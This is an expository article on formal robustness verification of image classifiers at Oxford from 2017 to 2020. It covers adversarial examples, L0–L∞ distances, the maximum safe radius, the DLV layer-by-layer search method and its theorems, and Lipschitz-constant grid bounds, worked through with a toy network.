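# Safety verification and maximum safe radius computation for image classifiers at Oxford, 2017–2020

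## Adversarial examples and what it means to prove a classifier safe

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the type of traffic sign in a photograph. Many classifiers are deep neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers fitted to labelled pictures during training. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement. In papers published between 2017 and 2020, Marta Kwiatkowska's group at the University of Oxford, with colleagues at Liverpool and elsewhere, applied it to image classifiers. The researchers tried to prove that a classifier gives the same label to every picture close to a given one, or to find a close picture that gets a different label.

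The work responds to a weakness that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network they studied, they could turn a correctly classified image into a near-identical one that the network misclassified. They called these altered images adversarial examples.

### How a network turns a picture into a class

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one for each grey pixel or three for each colour pixel. Each number is one dimension. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, measures 28 by 28 grey pixels and has 784 dimensions. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for networks trained on the ImageNet collection, has 150,528. The numbers run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to lie between 0 and 1.

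The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write this step as zₖ = σₖ(Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ), where z₀ is the picture, Wₖ the weights, bₖ the constants and σₖ the non-linear function. A common choice for σₖ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. A softmax function often converts the scores into probabilities.

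Suppose a toy network classifies pictures of 2 by 2 grey pixels, and one picture has values of 0.8 and 0.5 in the top row and 0.4 and 0.3 in the bottom row. The network's middle layer has two units. The first subtracts the sum of the bottom row from the sum of the top row, the second does the reverse, and ReLU sets any negative result to zero. The top row sums to 1.3 and the bottom row to 0.7, so the units hold 0.6 and 0. The output layer uses these values as the scores for classes A and B, with ties going to B. The network therefore classifies the picture as A, with a softmax probability of about 65%.

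Lowering the first pixel from 0.8 to 0.5 and raising the one below it from 0.4 to 0.8 makes the rows sum to 1.0 and 1.1. The unit values are then 0 and 0.1, and the network outputs B. If the two pictures count as close, and A is the right answer for both, the second picture is an adversarial example.

Real networks have far more weights, and much smaller changes are enough to fool them. Szegedy and colleagues altered a set of photographs in ways that were hard to see, and AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, classified all the altered versions as "ostrich". In their MNIST experiments, random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, made the digits barely readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth of that size reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. The images that cause these errors occupy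 small regions that random sampling is unlikely to hit, so testing on random variations can miss them.

Wu's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2020), describes how changing one pixel in a photograph of a traffic sign changed a network's answer from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight". Wu calls such cases somewhat artificial, since a self-driving car would also rely on other sensors. The basic definition of an adversarial example has stayed stable, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes it as a natural input with a small, deliberate change that makes the model's output wrong.

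### Four ways to measure "close"

Judging whether two pictures are close requires a distance measure. The Oxford papers use four distance measures, and the two changed pixels in the toy picture give a different value under each.

| Distance | Definition | Value for the toy picture |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (Hamming) | Number of changed values | 2 |
| L1 (Manhattan) | Sum of the sizes of the changes | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
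| L2 (Euclidean) | Square root of the sum of the squared changes | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| L∞ (Chebyshev) | Largest single change | 0.4 |

The last three distances are norms. Much of the literature also calls L0 a norm, but Wu points out that it fails one of the requirements, because doubling every change doubles the other three distances but not L0. Colour images can cause further confusion, because the number of changed pixels can be a third of the number of changed dimensions.

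The images a proof covers depend on the distance used. On MNIST, a limit of 0.1 under L∞ allows all 784 pixels to change by 0.1, which adds up to 2.8 under L2 and 78.4 under L1. The same limit excludes changing a single pixel from black to white, although that change measures only 1 under L0, L1 and L2. Wu suggests L0 for dirt or an obstruction on the camera and L∞ for a change in brightness. None of the four distances models human vision. In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) state that the distance should ideally reflect how similar two images look to a person, but that researchers use these formulas in practice.

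### Pointwise robustness and the maximum safe radius

Accuracy on a test set is an average over many pictures. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) studied the safety of individual decisions, using a property called pointwise robustness. A classifier is pointwise robust at a picture, for a distance d, if it assigns the same class to every input within d of that picture. These inputs form a "ball" around the picture. A proof for one photograph of a stop sign therefore does not carry over to another photograph of the same sign.

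Pointwise robustness is a yes-or-no matter for each choice of d. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, ask instead for the largest distance that is still safe. The maximum safe radius (MSR) of a picture α is the distance to its nearest adversarial example:

MSR(α) = min ‖α − α′‖ over all α′ with N(α′) ≠ N(α)

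Here N(α) is the class the network assigns to α. The full definition limits the search to a ball of chosen radius d and sets the MSR just above d if the ball contains no adversarial example. One can also restrict α′ to a particular wrong class, for instance to measure how far a "stop" sign is from "speed limit 80". The papers call this targeted safety.

Szegedy and colleagues had posed nearly the same problem in 2013. They looked for the smallest change r, measured by L2, such that the image x + r was assigned a chosen class and its pixels stayed between 0 and 1. They noted that the exact answer is hard to compute in general, so they approximated it. The nearest adversarial example can be no farther away than the one a search finds, so the distance found is an upper bound on the MSR that a better search may lower.

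Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a cat, using the L0 distance, which counts changed pixels. Making the network err takes five changed pixels if they must all be in the grass, four if they must be in the trees, and three if they must be in the sky or on the cat. It takes only two if the changes can be spread across these areas. A search of only the grass would give an upper bound of five, which is correct but well above the true value. Proving that the MSR is two also requires showing that no change to a single pixel is enough. This gives a lower bound, which is a distance within which there are no adversarial examples.

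One can find the MSR of the toy network by hand. If every pixel moves by less than 0.15, the difference between the two rows, which starts at 0.6, falls by less than 4 × 0.15 = 0.6. It stays above zero, so the answer stays A. This argument covers infinitely many pictures and gives a lower bound of 0.15 under L∞. Moving all four pixels by exactly 0.15 produces a tie, which the network labels B, so the upper bound is also 0.15 and the MSR is exactly 0.15. The adversarial example found earlier gave a valid upper bound of 0.4, more than twice the MSR. Under L0, L1 and L2 the MSR is 1, 0.6 and 0.3, while the same example gave upper bounds of 2, 0.7 and 0.5. The proof works because it limits how fast the scores can change, as the Lipschitz constant does in the later Oxford papers.

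Checking images one at a time is practical only for small problems. An MNIST image with 256 grey levels has 199,920 variants that differ in one pixel, which a computer can check, but about 20 billion that differ in exactly two. If every pixel can keep its grey level or shift by one level up or down, the number of variants is 3 to the power of 784, which has 375 digits. A verifier has to cover most of these without checking them individually. In *Safety Verification for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, the abstract of a 2018 lecture, Kwiatkowska distinguished her group's work, which aimed to rule out adversarial examples, from heuristic searches for them, which cannot do this.

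### Sound and complete

A verifier can fail by certifying a property that does not hold, reporting a violation that does not exist, or giving no answer. Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and reports a violation only when there is one.

A program that tests a thousand random variations of an image and then reports that the classifier is safe is unsound, because an adversarial example may lie among the variations it skipped. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. For a region of inputs, they compute a set of outputs somewhat larger than the set the network can produce, because the larger set is easier to handle. If all of it falls within the correct class,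 the classifier is safe on that region. If some of it falls outside, the verifier cannot determine whether that part contains any real output, so a reported violation may be spurious.

Usage of "sound" and "complete" varies, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes, and the first Oxford paper is an example. Huang and colleagues describe their layer-by-layer analysis as sound, and as complete if the steps of the search are fine enough, a condition they call minimality. Liu and colleagues describe the same method as always complete, but sound only under minimality. The difference seems to be one of vocabulary. Any adversarial example that the search finds in the region is genuine with or without minimality, but finding none proves that none exist only if minimality holds. For someone who wants adversarial examples, minimality concerns whether the search finds them all, while for someone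 who wants a certificate of safety, it concerns whether the certificate is true, which Liu and colleagues call soundness.

### What stands in for a specification

Proving a program correct requires a precise statement of what it should do. A program that sorts a list, for example, must output the same items as the input, in ascending order. Nobody has a comparable formula that separates pictures of automobiles from all other grids of pixels, and Huang and colleagues identify this as the main difficulty with image classification. They represent human perception, the standard for correctness, as a function f, which the network learns to approximate from a finite number of examples. The verifier has no access to f beyond those examples. The traditional measure of correctness, risk, is the probability of misclassification over the expected distribution of pictures, so a network with low risk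 can still make an error right next to any particular picture.

Huang and colleagues assume that the given picture is surrounded by a region, written η, in which a human could not tell any point from the original, so all its points have the same true class. The verifier then no longer needs f and only has to check that the network assigns the same class throughout η. The user supplies the region, typically as a radius and a norm, and a family of manipulations, which are permitted changes such as scratches or a shift in camera angle.

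The result depends heavily on the radius the user chooses for the ball around the original image. Enough added ink turns a handwritten 3 into an 8, and a ball wide enough to include that picture would count the network's correct answer, "8", as a failure. In Wu's thesis, an adversarial example must be similar in meaning to the original, and a human judge must give both images the same class while the network gives them different ones. Wu's formula for the maximum safe radius (MSR) includes only the condition on the network and uses the ball in place of the other two. Wu adds that the radius should depend on what people can still recognise, but the definition includes no procedure for finding that radius.

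The assumption also applies to the layers inside the network. DLV, the tool that Huang and colleagues built, works through the layers one by one, so they assume a similar region at each layer, containing values that a human observer "believes to be so close" to the original ones that the class should not change. This part of the assumption is much harder to check, because people cannot compare two lists of values from the middle of a network as they can compare two photographs.

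A proof that the network's answer is constant across a region does not show that the answer is correct. If the network misclassifies the original picture, the same proof shows that it is wrong throughout the region. Wu's definition therefore starts from a picture on which the network and the human judge agree.

### The papers and their tools

Huang and colleagues, all four then at Oxford, put their paper online in October 2016 and published it at the 2017 conference on Computer Aided Verification (CAV). Their method, DLV (Deep Learning Verification), divides a region into small steps and searches it exhaustively, layer by layer. Under the minimality condition, it is guaranteed to find a misclassification if the region contains one. Kwiatkowska later called DLV the first practical automated verification method for pointwise robustness. This is the group's own assessment, and Reluplex, a verifier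 by Guy Katz and colleagues, appeared at the same conference.

Matthew Wicker and colleagues released their paper in October 2017 and published it in 2018 at TACAS, a conference on tools for building and analysing systems. By then Huang had moved to Liverpool, and Wicker was at the University of Georgia. Their tool, SafeCV, added a search that needs no knowledge of the network's internals. Two players take turns in this search, the first choosing a visually prominent part of the picture and the second choosing which pixels to change within it.

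Wu and colleagues put the DeepGame paper online in July 2018, revised it in March 2019, and published the journal version in 2020. The game already produced upper bounds on the maximum safe radius (MSR), and DeepGame added lower bounds. It also added a second measure, feature robustness, for the case where an opponent decides which parts of the image may change.

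## Proof by layer-by-layer search: the DLV method

The region around a picture can contain infinitely many points, but DLV can test only a finite number. Huang and colleagues give conditions under which those tests determine whether the whole region is safe. DLV then repeats the search inside the network, on the numbers the picture produces in the hidden layers (those between input and output).

### Regions, manipulations and ladders

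The activation of a picture x in layer k is the list of numbers that x produces there. Layer 0 is the input, so the activation there is the picture itself. DLV places a region ηₖ around the activation in layer k. When DLV selects the region automatically, it uses a box in which each chosen dimension can move up or down by a fixed amount and the other dimensions keep their values.

A manipulation maps one activation to another. Users can define their own manipulations or use the tool's automatic ones, which move one or more of the chosen dimensions up or down by a fixed step that the paper calls a span. Each dimension can go down, stay or go up, and at least one must move, so d dimensions give 3ᵈ − 1 manipulations. For two dimensions, that is eight.

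Every manipulation also defines a box with the old and new activations at opposite corners. For example, changing two pixels from (0.4, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.4) defines the square of all pairs of values in between. A single manipulation tests only those two corners, but the proof must cover every point in the box. Huang and colleagues therefore require that the boxes of the manipulations available at a point together surround it, and they call such manipulations valid.

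A ladder is a sequence of activations that starts at the original one. Each later activation is produced by applying a valid manipulation to the previous one, and the ladder ends when the next manipulation would leave the region. The possible ladders form a tree, with the original activation as its root and a branch for each manipulation available at each point. The tree is complete if it includes every available manipulation, and covering if the boxes along its branches fill the region. The fast gradient sign method is a common attack that moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the network's error. It follows a single path, and its tests do not cover the region, so failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that the region contains none.

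DLV looks for class changes along the ladders. Let diff(a, b) be 0 if the activations a and b lead to the same class, and 1 if they do not. The total variation of the region is the largest number of class changes on any one ladder a₀, a₁, …, aⱼ:

V(N; ηₖ) = sup Σₜ diff(aₜ, aₜ₊₁)

The region has zero variation if no step on any ladder changes the class. The class always comes from the output layer, even when the manipulation acts on a hidden layer.

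### Safety of a region and safety of the tested points

Huang and colleagues define two kinds of safety. A network N has general safety for x and ηₖ, written N, ηₖ ⊨ x, if every activation in ηₖ leads to the same class as x. In layer 0, this is pointwise robustness over the region η₀. A network is safe with respect to a set of manipulations Δₖ, written N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x, if the region has zero variation over a complete and covering set of ladders built from Δₖ. The user wants to know whether general safety holds, but the property a finite search can check is safety with respect to manipulations.

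The paper connects the two in its first two theorems. It gives no written proofs, but the arguments are short.

**Theorem 1.** N, ηₖ ⊨ x implies N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x, for any set of manipulations Δₖ.

Every activation on a ladder lies in the region, so if all activations in the region lead to the same class, no step on a ladder can change the class. A class change on a ladder therefore disproves general safety in that layer.

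A certificate needs the reverse direction, which requires an extra condition called minimality. Suppose a manipulation raises a single pixel from 0.4 to 0.6, and the network outputs A at both ends but B at 0.5. Testing only the two ends misses the B. Huang and colleagues call a manipulation minimal if it cannot be split into two smaller manipulations that meet at a point whose class differs from the class at both ends. The step from 0.4 to 0.6 is therefore not minimal. The condition allows the two ends to have different classes, because testing them detects that change.

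This definition has to range over all possible manipulations, not just those in Δₖ. Otherwise any coarse step would count as minimal whenever Δₖ contained no finer step to split it.

**Theorem 2.** N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x implies N, ηₖ ⊨ x, if the manipulations in Δₖ are minimal.

Because the tree is covering, every activation in the region lies in the box of some step on a ladder. The ladder starts at the activation of x and never changes class, so both ends of the step have the class of x. A minimal step cannot skip over a class change inside its box, so every activation in the box also has the class of x.

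### Carrying the proof into deeper layers

Huang and colleagues accept that deciding whether a set of manipulations is minimal is intractable for a deep network. They partly address this by repeating the search in deeper layers with steps that refine the earlier ones. They search layer by layer because researchers think that deep networks gradually transform images until a simple linear rule can separate the classes.

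Moving from layer k−1 to layer k requires a link between the two regions. Let φₖ be the function that computes layer k from layer k−1, and let ψₖ map activations in the opposite direction. The new region must contain the activation of x, and mapping it back must cover the old region:

ηₖ₋₁ ⊆ ψₖ(ηₖ)

If ψₖ is the inverse of φₖ, every activation in the layer k−1 region has a counterpart in the layer k region. The two lead to the same class, so general safety in layer k implies general safety in layer k−1.

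The manipulations in successive layers must also be linked. A manipulation in layer k−1 is refinable if some sequence of manipulations in layer k leads from the image of its starting point under φₖ to the image of its end point. Δₖ is a "refinement by layer" if every valid manipulation at every activation in the layer k−1 region is refinable.

**Theorem 3.** If Δₖ is a refinement by layer of ηₖ₋₁, Δₖ₋₁ and ηₖ, then N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x implies N, ηₖ₋₁, Δₖ₋₁ ⊨ x.

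If a step in layer k−1 changed the class, the matching sequence in layer k would begin in one class and end in another, so at least one of its steps would also change the class. That contradicts zero variation in layer k.

These implications all run from deep layers to shallow ones, so each further layer is a stricter test, and a search there may find a class change that an earlier one missed. A proof about the picture itself needs the following chain:

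N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x ⟹ N, ηₖ ⊨ x ⟹ N, ηₖ₋₁ ⊨ x ⟹ … ⟹ N, η₀ ⊨ x

This chain starts with Theorem 2, so the manipulations must be minimal in at least one layer. Refinement cannot replace minimality, because Theorem 3 only links one finite set of tests to another.

### The algorithm

Algorithm 1 in the paper puts these pieces together. The user chooses a starting layer, and DLV carries out three steps in each layer k from there:

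1. Choose a region ηₖ. After the starting layer, this region must cover the previous one when DLV maps it back.
2. Choose a set of manipulations Δₖ. After the starting layer, this set must be a refinement by layer of the previous one.
3. Check whether N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x. If it holds, report that N is safe at x with respect to this region and these manipulations, and continue to layer k+1. If it does not, report an adversarial example.

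The procedure ends when it finds a misclassification or reaches the output layer. The user sets the starting layer, the number of dimensions to search, the size and number of the spans, and some parameters that limit the computation used in the search. Users enter these values in a configuration file, according to *DLV (Deep Learning Verification)*, the guide to the released code by Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues.

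In the starting layer, DLV computes the average of all the values in the activation and selects the dimensions whose values lie furthest from it. The reasoning is that extreme values represent more explicit knowledge, so that changing them is more likely to change the class. Huang and colleagues also tried selecting dimensions by derivatives computed over several layers, but found this less effective in their experiments. Each selected dimension p, with span sₚ and number of spans mₚ, can then range over

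[value − sₚmₚ, value + sₚmₚ]

For each selected dimension, DLV considers the units in the next layer that depend on it and picks the one whose value is furthest from that layer's average. It builds a box from the picked units and enlarges it until it covers the previous region. It then adjusts the spans, without changing the region, so that at most h new steps can reproduce each old step. DLV adapts h along with the spans.

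### The role of the Z3 solver

DLV leaves much of this checking to Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. An SMT solver takes a logical formula, here one about linear arithmetic on real numbers, and tries to find values that make it true or prove that none exist. Wicker and colleagues describe an early verification approach that encoded an entire network as a set of constraints, whereas DLV gives Z3 smaller problems.

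One formula, for coverage, requires every activation in the old region to be among those that DLV obtains by mapping the new region back. Another, for refinement, requires that for every activation in the old region and every direction in which a manipulation can move it, some sequence of at most h new steps reproduces the move. Refinement formulas are harder to solve than the search for class changes within a layer, because they combine "for all" with "there exists", while the search needs only "there exists".

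Z3 also helps turn hidden-layer values back into a picture. DLV works backwards from layer k to the input, one layer at a time, and requires the values it finds in each layer to lie in that layer's region. If the layer uses the sigmoid function, DLV applies the function's inverse. For piecewise linear functions such as ReLU, Z3 searches for values that fit. DLV then runs the resulting picture through the network to obtain its class. Any picture that produces the right values in layer k is suitable, because the class depends only on those values.

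Some combinations of hidden values correspond to no picture, so DLV discards them. In the toy network from the introduction, for example, at least one of the two middle units is always zero, so no picture can produce the values 0.6 and 0.1.

An adversarial example that DLV has mapped back is thus a real picture that the network classifies differently, but it may be far from the original. A class change in layer k shows that η₀ is unsafe only if one of the pictures that produce it lies in η₀, which needs a separate check. If the user starts in a hidden layer and specifies no η₀, Huang and colleagues suggest checking only whether a picture with a different class exists. A "safe" verdict from such a run applies to a region of hidden values and gives no radius in pixels.

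### A network with two inputs

In the smallest experiment in the conference version of the paper, Huang et al. (2017) apply the method to a network that decides whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve. The network has two inputs, three hidden layers of 20 ReLU units each, and two outputs. They trained it on 5,000 points, and its accuracy exceeds 99%.

They start from the input (3.59, 1.11) in layer 0, with a span of 1 and one span in each direction. The region is therefore

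η₀ = [3.59 − 1, 3.59 + 1] × [1.11 − 1, 1.11 + 1] = [2.59, 4.59] × [0.11, 2.11]

The eight manipulations lead to eight further points, so DLV tests nine in all:

| | 2.59 | 3.59 | 4.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2.11** | (2.59, 2.11) | (3.59, 2.11) | (4.59, 2.11) |
| **1.11** | (2.59, 1.11) | (3.59, 1.11), the input | (4.59, 1.11) |
| **0.11** | (2.59, 0.11) | (3.59, 0.11) | (4.59, 0.11) |

One ladder goes from the input to (4.59, 1.11) and then to (4.59, 2.11). Another step to the right from there would leave the region. The network gives all nine points the same class, so no ladder contains a class change and N, η₀, Δ₀ ⊨ x holds. DLV reports that the network is safe with respect to this region and these manipulations.

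The region nevertheless contains points of the other class between the tested points, so N, η₀ ⊨ x is false, and it would be wrong to read the report as covering the whole square. This does not contradict Theorem 2, because a step of length 1 that passes over a class change is not minimal.

DLV then moves to the first hidden layer, where it chooses a region that covers the original square and a set of manipulations that refines the earlier steps. Mapped back to the plane, the new test points fall in different places from the original nine, and the network puts one of them in the other class. The check N, η₁, Δ₁ ⊨ x therefore fails, and DLV reports an adversarial example.

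A finer grid in the input layer might also have found the error. Steps of 0.1 would have needed 21 × 21 = 441 points, which take little computation to test. The same spacing would be impossible with hundreds of inputs. Moving to the hidden layer changes where the tests fall and ties their spacing to the network's weights, but it does not ensure that they hit every region of the other class. If the region had been smaller, the search in the first hidden layer might have missed it too, and no theorem in the paper determines in which layer DLV would find it.

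### Where the tool departs from the theorems

In their abstract, Huang and colleagues call a network that passes the check "safe for the given parameters". The qualification matters because the tool relaxes or assumes several conditions that the theorems require. For example, the toy network outputs A as long as the top row has the larger sum. The toy picture, with 0.8 and 0.5 above 0.4 and 0.3, therefore has a maximum safe radius of 0.15 under L∞, so a region in which each pixel can move by 0.2 contains adversarial examples.

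**Minimal manipulations.** DLV cannot compute minimal manipulations for a realistic network, so it uses spans that the user sets or that the tool derives from the previous layer. With these spans it can miss adversarial examples, as the two-input network shows. The theorem remains correct, but running DLV does not establish that the theorem's condition holds.

**Refinement to a precision ε.** Exact refinement by layer tends to produce very small spans, which make the search unacceptably slow. DLV therefore doesn't require the sequence of new steps to end exactly at the activation that the old step produced. That activation only has to lie in the box of the last new step, whose two ends may be at most ε apart. This approximation can hide an adversarial example, since the activation inside the box may have a different class from both ends, and the argument for Theorem 3 then fails. Minimal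 steps would rule this out, but DLV cannot check that steps are minimal. Huang and colleagues set ε to 0.1 for the two-input network and to 1.0 for the image networks, where the initial span was also 1.0.

**Selected dimensions.** Searching only the dimensions with the most extreme values can also miss adversarial examples. The pixels in the toy picture average 0.5, so if DLV selects two dimensions, it takes the pixels at 0.8 and 0.3, which are furthest from that average. Lowering the first to 0.6 and raising the second to 0.5 leaves row sums of 1.1 and 0.9, so the network still outputs A. The search finds no adversarial example, although changing all four pixels by 0.2 gives B. Its result holds only for changes to the two selected pixels.

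In practice, DLV can search only a small fraction of a layer's dimensions. For MNIST, it started in the first hidden layer and searched at most 150 dimensions. Huang and colleagues report that the first layer of a small digit network has 21,632 dimensions, so 150 would be less than 1% of the layer. Selecting dimensions also weakens the link between layers, because changing one pixel usually changes many units in the next layer, including units that DLV has not selected.

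Even the selected dimensions are too many to search together. If each of 150 dimensions can decrease, stay the same or increase, there are about 3.7 × 10⁷¹ combinations. DLV therefore divides the dimensions into separate groups, called features, and assumes that it can manipulate the groups one at a time in any order. The MNIST run used groups of five dimensions. Each group has 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so 30 groups have 7,290 in total. In the paper's notation, one problem of size O(2^(d₁+…+dₘ)) becomes m problems of sizes O(2^d₁) to O(2^dₘ).

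The toy picture shows how this can miss an adversarial example that appears only when two features change together. Let the top row be one feature and the bottom row another. Lowering both top pixels by 0.2 gives row sums of 0.9 and 0.7, and the network outputs A. Raising both bottom pixels by 0.2 instead gives 1.3 and 1.1, and the network still outputs A. Making both changes gives 0.9 and 1.1, and the network outputs B.

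DLV can recover some of these combinations because, while it searches one feature, it may hold the other dimensions at values it has already changed. It can search the features in one fixed order (single-path search) or in every possible order (multi-path search). Multi-path search may find adversarial examples closer to the original. But the reduction connects the features through only one point each, which leaves most combinations of values untested.

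In an appendix to the preprint, Huang and colleagues defend independence as a reasonable assumption. They argue that a dog's eyes and ears, for example, can be regarded as separate features, and that features become more independent in deeper layers. The defence is weak for two reasons. First, the tool forms its features from dimensions with extreme values, and nothing ensures that a group of five such dimensions corresponds to an eye or an ear. Second, even if eyes and ears do vary independently, the network combines evidence from both, so small changes to both may alter the class when neither change would alone.

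**Functions without an inverse.** ReLU and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of a layer, both discard information, so neither has a true inverse. In the toy network, every picture whose top row exceeds its bottom row by 0.6 produces the same middle-layer values, 0.6 and 0. This ambiguity doesn't affect the class, which is the same for all these pictures. The argument from deep layers to shallow ones also still holds if ψₖ returns every activation that could have produced a given result.

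DLV may discard a real adversarial example when it maps a point back through several layers. Z3 may choose intermediate values that no picture can produce when other values would have led to one, and DLV would miss that picture unless it went back and tried them. For max-pooling, DLV narrows the options further by replacing only the largest value in each block and keeping the original values for the rest. Huang and colleagues consider it safe to discard a point when Z3 finds nothing, but that holds only if the search has considered every possible set of intermediate values.

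### The argument from discrete pixels

Huang and colleagues answer the concern about gaps between test points by noting that digital images are discrete. No pixel can take a value between levels 102 and 103, for example, so a one-level step is minimal without further proof. If a manipulation moves two pixels by one level each, its box contains only the images at its corners, and other manipulations in the set reach the two corners that this one skips. Refinement must also stop once the steps reach one level. They conclude that repeated refinement can rule out adversarial examples in the region, even though computing minimal manipulations is impractical.

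This reasoning is correct for a search that covers every pixel of the input in steps of one level, which Huang and colleagues call "exhaustive, albeit impractical". The reasoning does not carry over easily to their image experiments, which started in the first hidden layer, or in the second for ImageNet, with an initial span of 1.0. Digital images can produce only finitely many hidden activations, but these do not lie on a regular grid with that spacing, so the tests can miss some of them. The reasoning also does not apply to the two-input network, whose inputs are points in a continuous plane.

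A more general answer requires a limit on how much the network's output can change between two test points. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), later work by Wicker and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues showed that a Lipschitz constant can provide this limit, and so guarantee the minimality that DLV had to assume.

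## Proof by grid and Lipschitz constant: bounding the maximum safe radius

Wicker and colleagues, and later Wu and colleagues, used Lipschitz constants to limit how fast the network's confidence can change as the image changes. If the network is confident at a test point, the class must therefore stay the same for some distance around it. Test points that are close enough together can then cover a whole ball of images. Wu and colleagues used this idea to relate the maximum safe radius (MSR) to the nearest adversarial example on a finite grid.

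### How fast confidence can change

Let N(α, c) be the confidence, from 0 to 1, that the network's softmax function assigns to class c for the picture α. A number ħ(c) is a Lipschitz constant for class c if every pair of pictures α and α′ satisfies

|N(α′, c) − N(α, c)| ≤ ħ(c) · ‖α′ − α‖ₖ

Here k is 1, 2 or ∞, depending on the distance used. Most common layers, including convolutional, ReLU, max-pooling and softmax layers, satisfy such a limit, and so does a network composed of them. Any number larger than a valid constant is also valid, so the smallest is called tight and larger ones loose.

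In the toy network from the introduction, the confidence in A depends only on s, the sum of the top row minus the sum of the bottom row. This confidence equals 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which changes by at most 1/4 per unit of s. Under L∞, a change of size t can move s by up to 4t, so ħ(A) is 1. Under L2, the same size of change can move s by up to 2t, so ħ(A) is 1/2, and under L1 by up to t, so ħ(A) is 1/4. Class B has the same constants because the two confidences sum to 1.

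The margin g(α) is the confidence in the network's chosen class minus the confidence in the runner-up. The toy picture has confidences of about 65% and 35%, and its margin is about 0.291. Before the class can change, some other class has to close this gap. The confidence in the chosen class a falls by at most ħ(a) per unit of distance, and the confidence in another class c rises by at most ħ(c). Let H be the largest value of ħ(a) + ħ(c) over all the other classes. The class then stays the same at every distance less than

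g(α) / H

For the toy picture, this formula gives 0.146 under L∞, 0.291 under L2 and 0.583 under L1. The true MSRs are 0.15, 0.3 and 0.6, so running the network once proves safety over almost the whole radius. The formula is this accurate because the toy network is nearly linear in this range and its tight constants are easy to find. Over a longer distance in a real network, it is usually pessimistic, since it assumes that the confidence falls at the maximum rate all the way. Measuring the margin again at many grid points can improve the bound.

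### The τ-grid and the finite problem

A τ-grid image differs from the original by a whole number of steps of size τ in every dimension. Wu and colleagues consider the finitely many grid images inside a ball of radius d around the original. The finite maximum safe radius (FMSR) is the distance from the original to the nearest adversarial example among them. If none of them is adversarial, the FMSR is set just above d, as the MSR is when the whole ball contains no adversarial example.

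The paper's formula for FMSR selects features, then dimensions within them, and then a number of steps for each dimension. This order suits the game that searches the grid. Because the features together contain every dimension, these choices can produce any grid picture, so the value of FMSR does not depend on how the features divide the picture.

For the toy network under L∞ with τ = 0.1, moving all four pixels one step against class A leaves s at 0.2, and the network still outputs A. Moving them two steps lowers s to −0.2, and the network outputs B. The FMSR is therefore 0.2, although the MSR is 0.15.

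### Proof of the error bound

One direction needs no assumption about the network. An adversarial example on the grid is still an adversarial example, so MSR ≤ FMSR.

For the other direction, take any picture in the ball and round each of its n dimensions to the nearest grid value. No dimension moves by more than τ/2, so the distance to the rounded picture is at most

(n(τ/2)ᵏ)^(1/k) = ½(nτᵏ)^(1/k) = ½d(k, τ)

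The distance between opposite corners of a grid cell is d(k, τ) = (nτᵏ)^(1/k), with d(∞, τ) = τ. Balls of radius r = d(k, τ)/2 around the grid images cover the region between them.

Wu and colleagues then call a grid picture a misclassification aggregator for radius r if it has a different class from the original whenever any picture within r of it does. So if an aggregator has the original class, every picture within r of it does too.

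Suppose that every grid picture is an aggregator, and let α* be the nearest adversarial example, at distance MSR. Some grid picture α″ lies within r of α*. It cannot have the original class, because α* would then have it too. So α″ is an adversarial example on the grid, and

FMSR ≤ ‖α − α″‖ ≤ ‖α − α*‖ + ‖α* − α″‖ ≤ MSR + r

The Lipschitz constants can be used to check whether a grid picture α′ is an aggregator. The class cannot change at a distance less than g(α′)/H from α′, so α′ is an aggregator if r ≤ g(α′)/H, leaving aside exact ties. Multiplying both sides by two gives the condition in the paper's central theorem.

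**Error-bound theorem.** If d(k, τ) ≤ 2g(α′)/H for every grid picture α′ in the ball, then FMSR − ½d(k, τ) ≤ MSR ≤ FMSR.

The paper states this for a chosen wrong class. The proof above uses the untargeted version because an aggregator guarantees only that α″ is assigned some wrong class, which may not be the chosen one.

The published proof also has a small gap at the edge of the ball. It relies on the claim that the grid pictures inside the ball are enough to cover it, but rounding can lead to a grid picture outside. For example, if every pixel of the toy picture moves by 0.19 under L∞, with d = 0.19 and τ = 0.1, the nearest grid picture inside the ball is 0.09 away, which is more than τ/2. Under L∞, making d a whole number of steps avoids this, provided that the grid also includes the limits of the pixel range. For the other distances, adding the grid pictures that lie up to r outside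 the ball closes the gap. The rest of the argument is unaffected.

### The size of the error for real pictures

The error bound ½d(k, τ) depends on the number of dimensions under L1 and L2, but not under L∞.

| Distance | d(k, τ) | Error, toy picture (n = 4) | Error, MNIST (n = 784) | Error, ImageNet (n = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | nτ | 2τ | 392τ | 75,264τ |
| L2 | √n · τ | τ | 14τ | about 194τ |
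| L∞ | τ | τ/2 | τ/2 | τ/2 |

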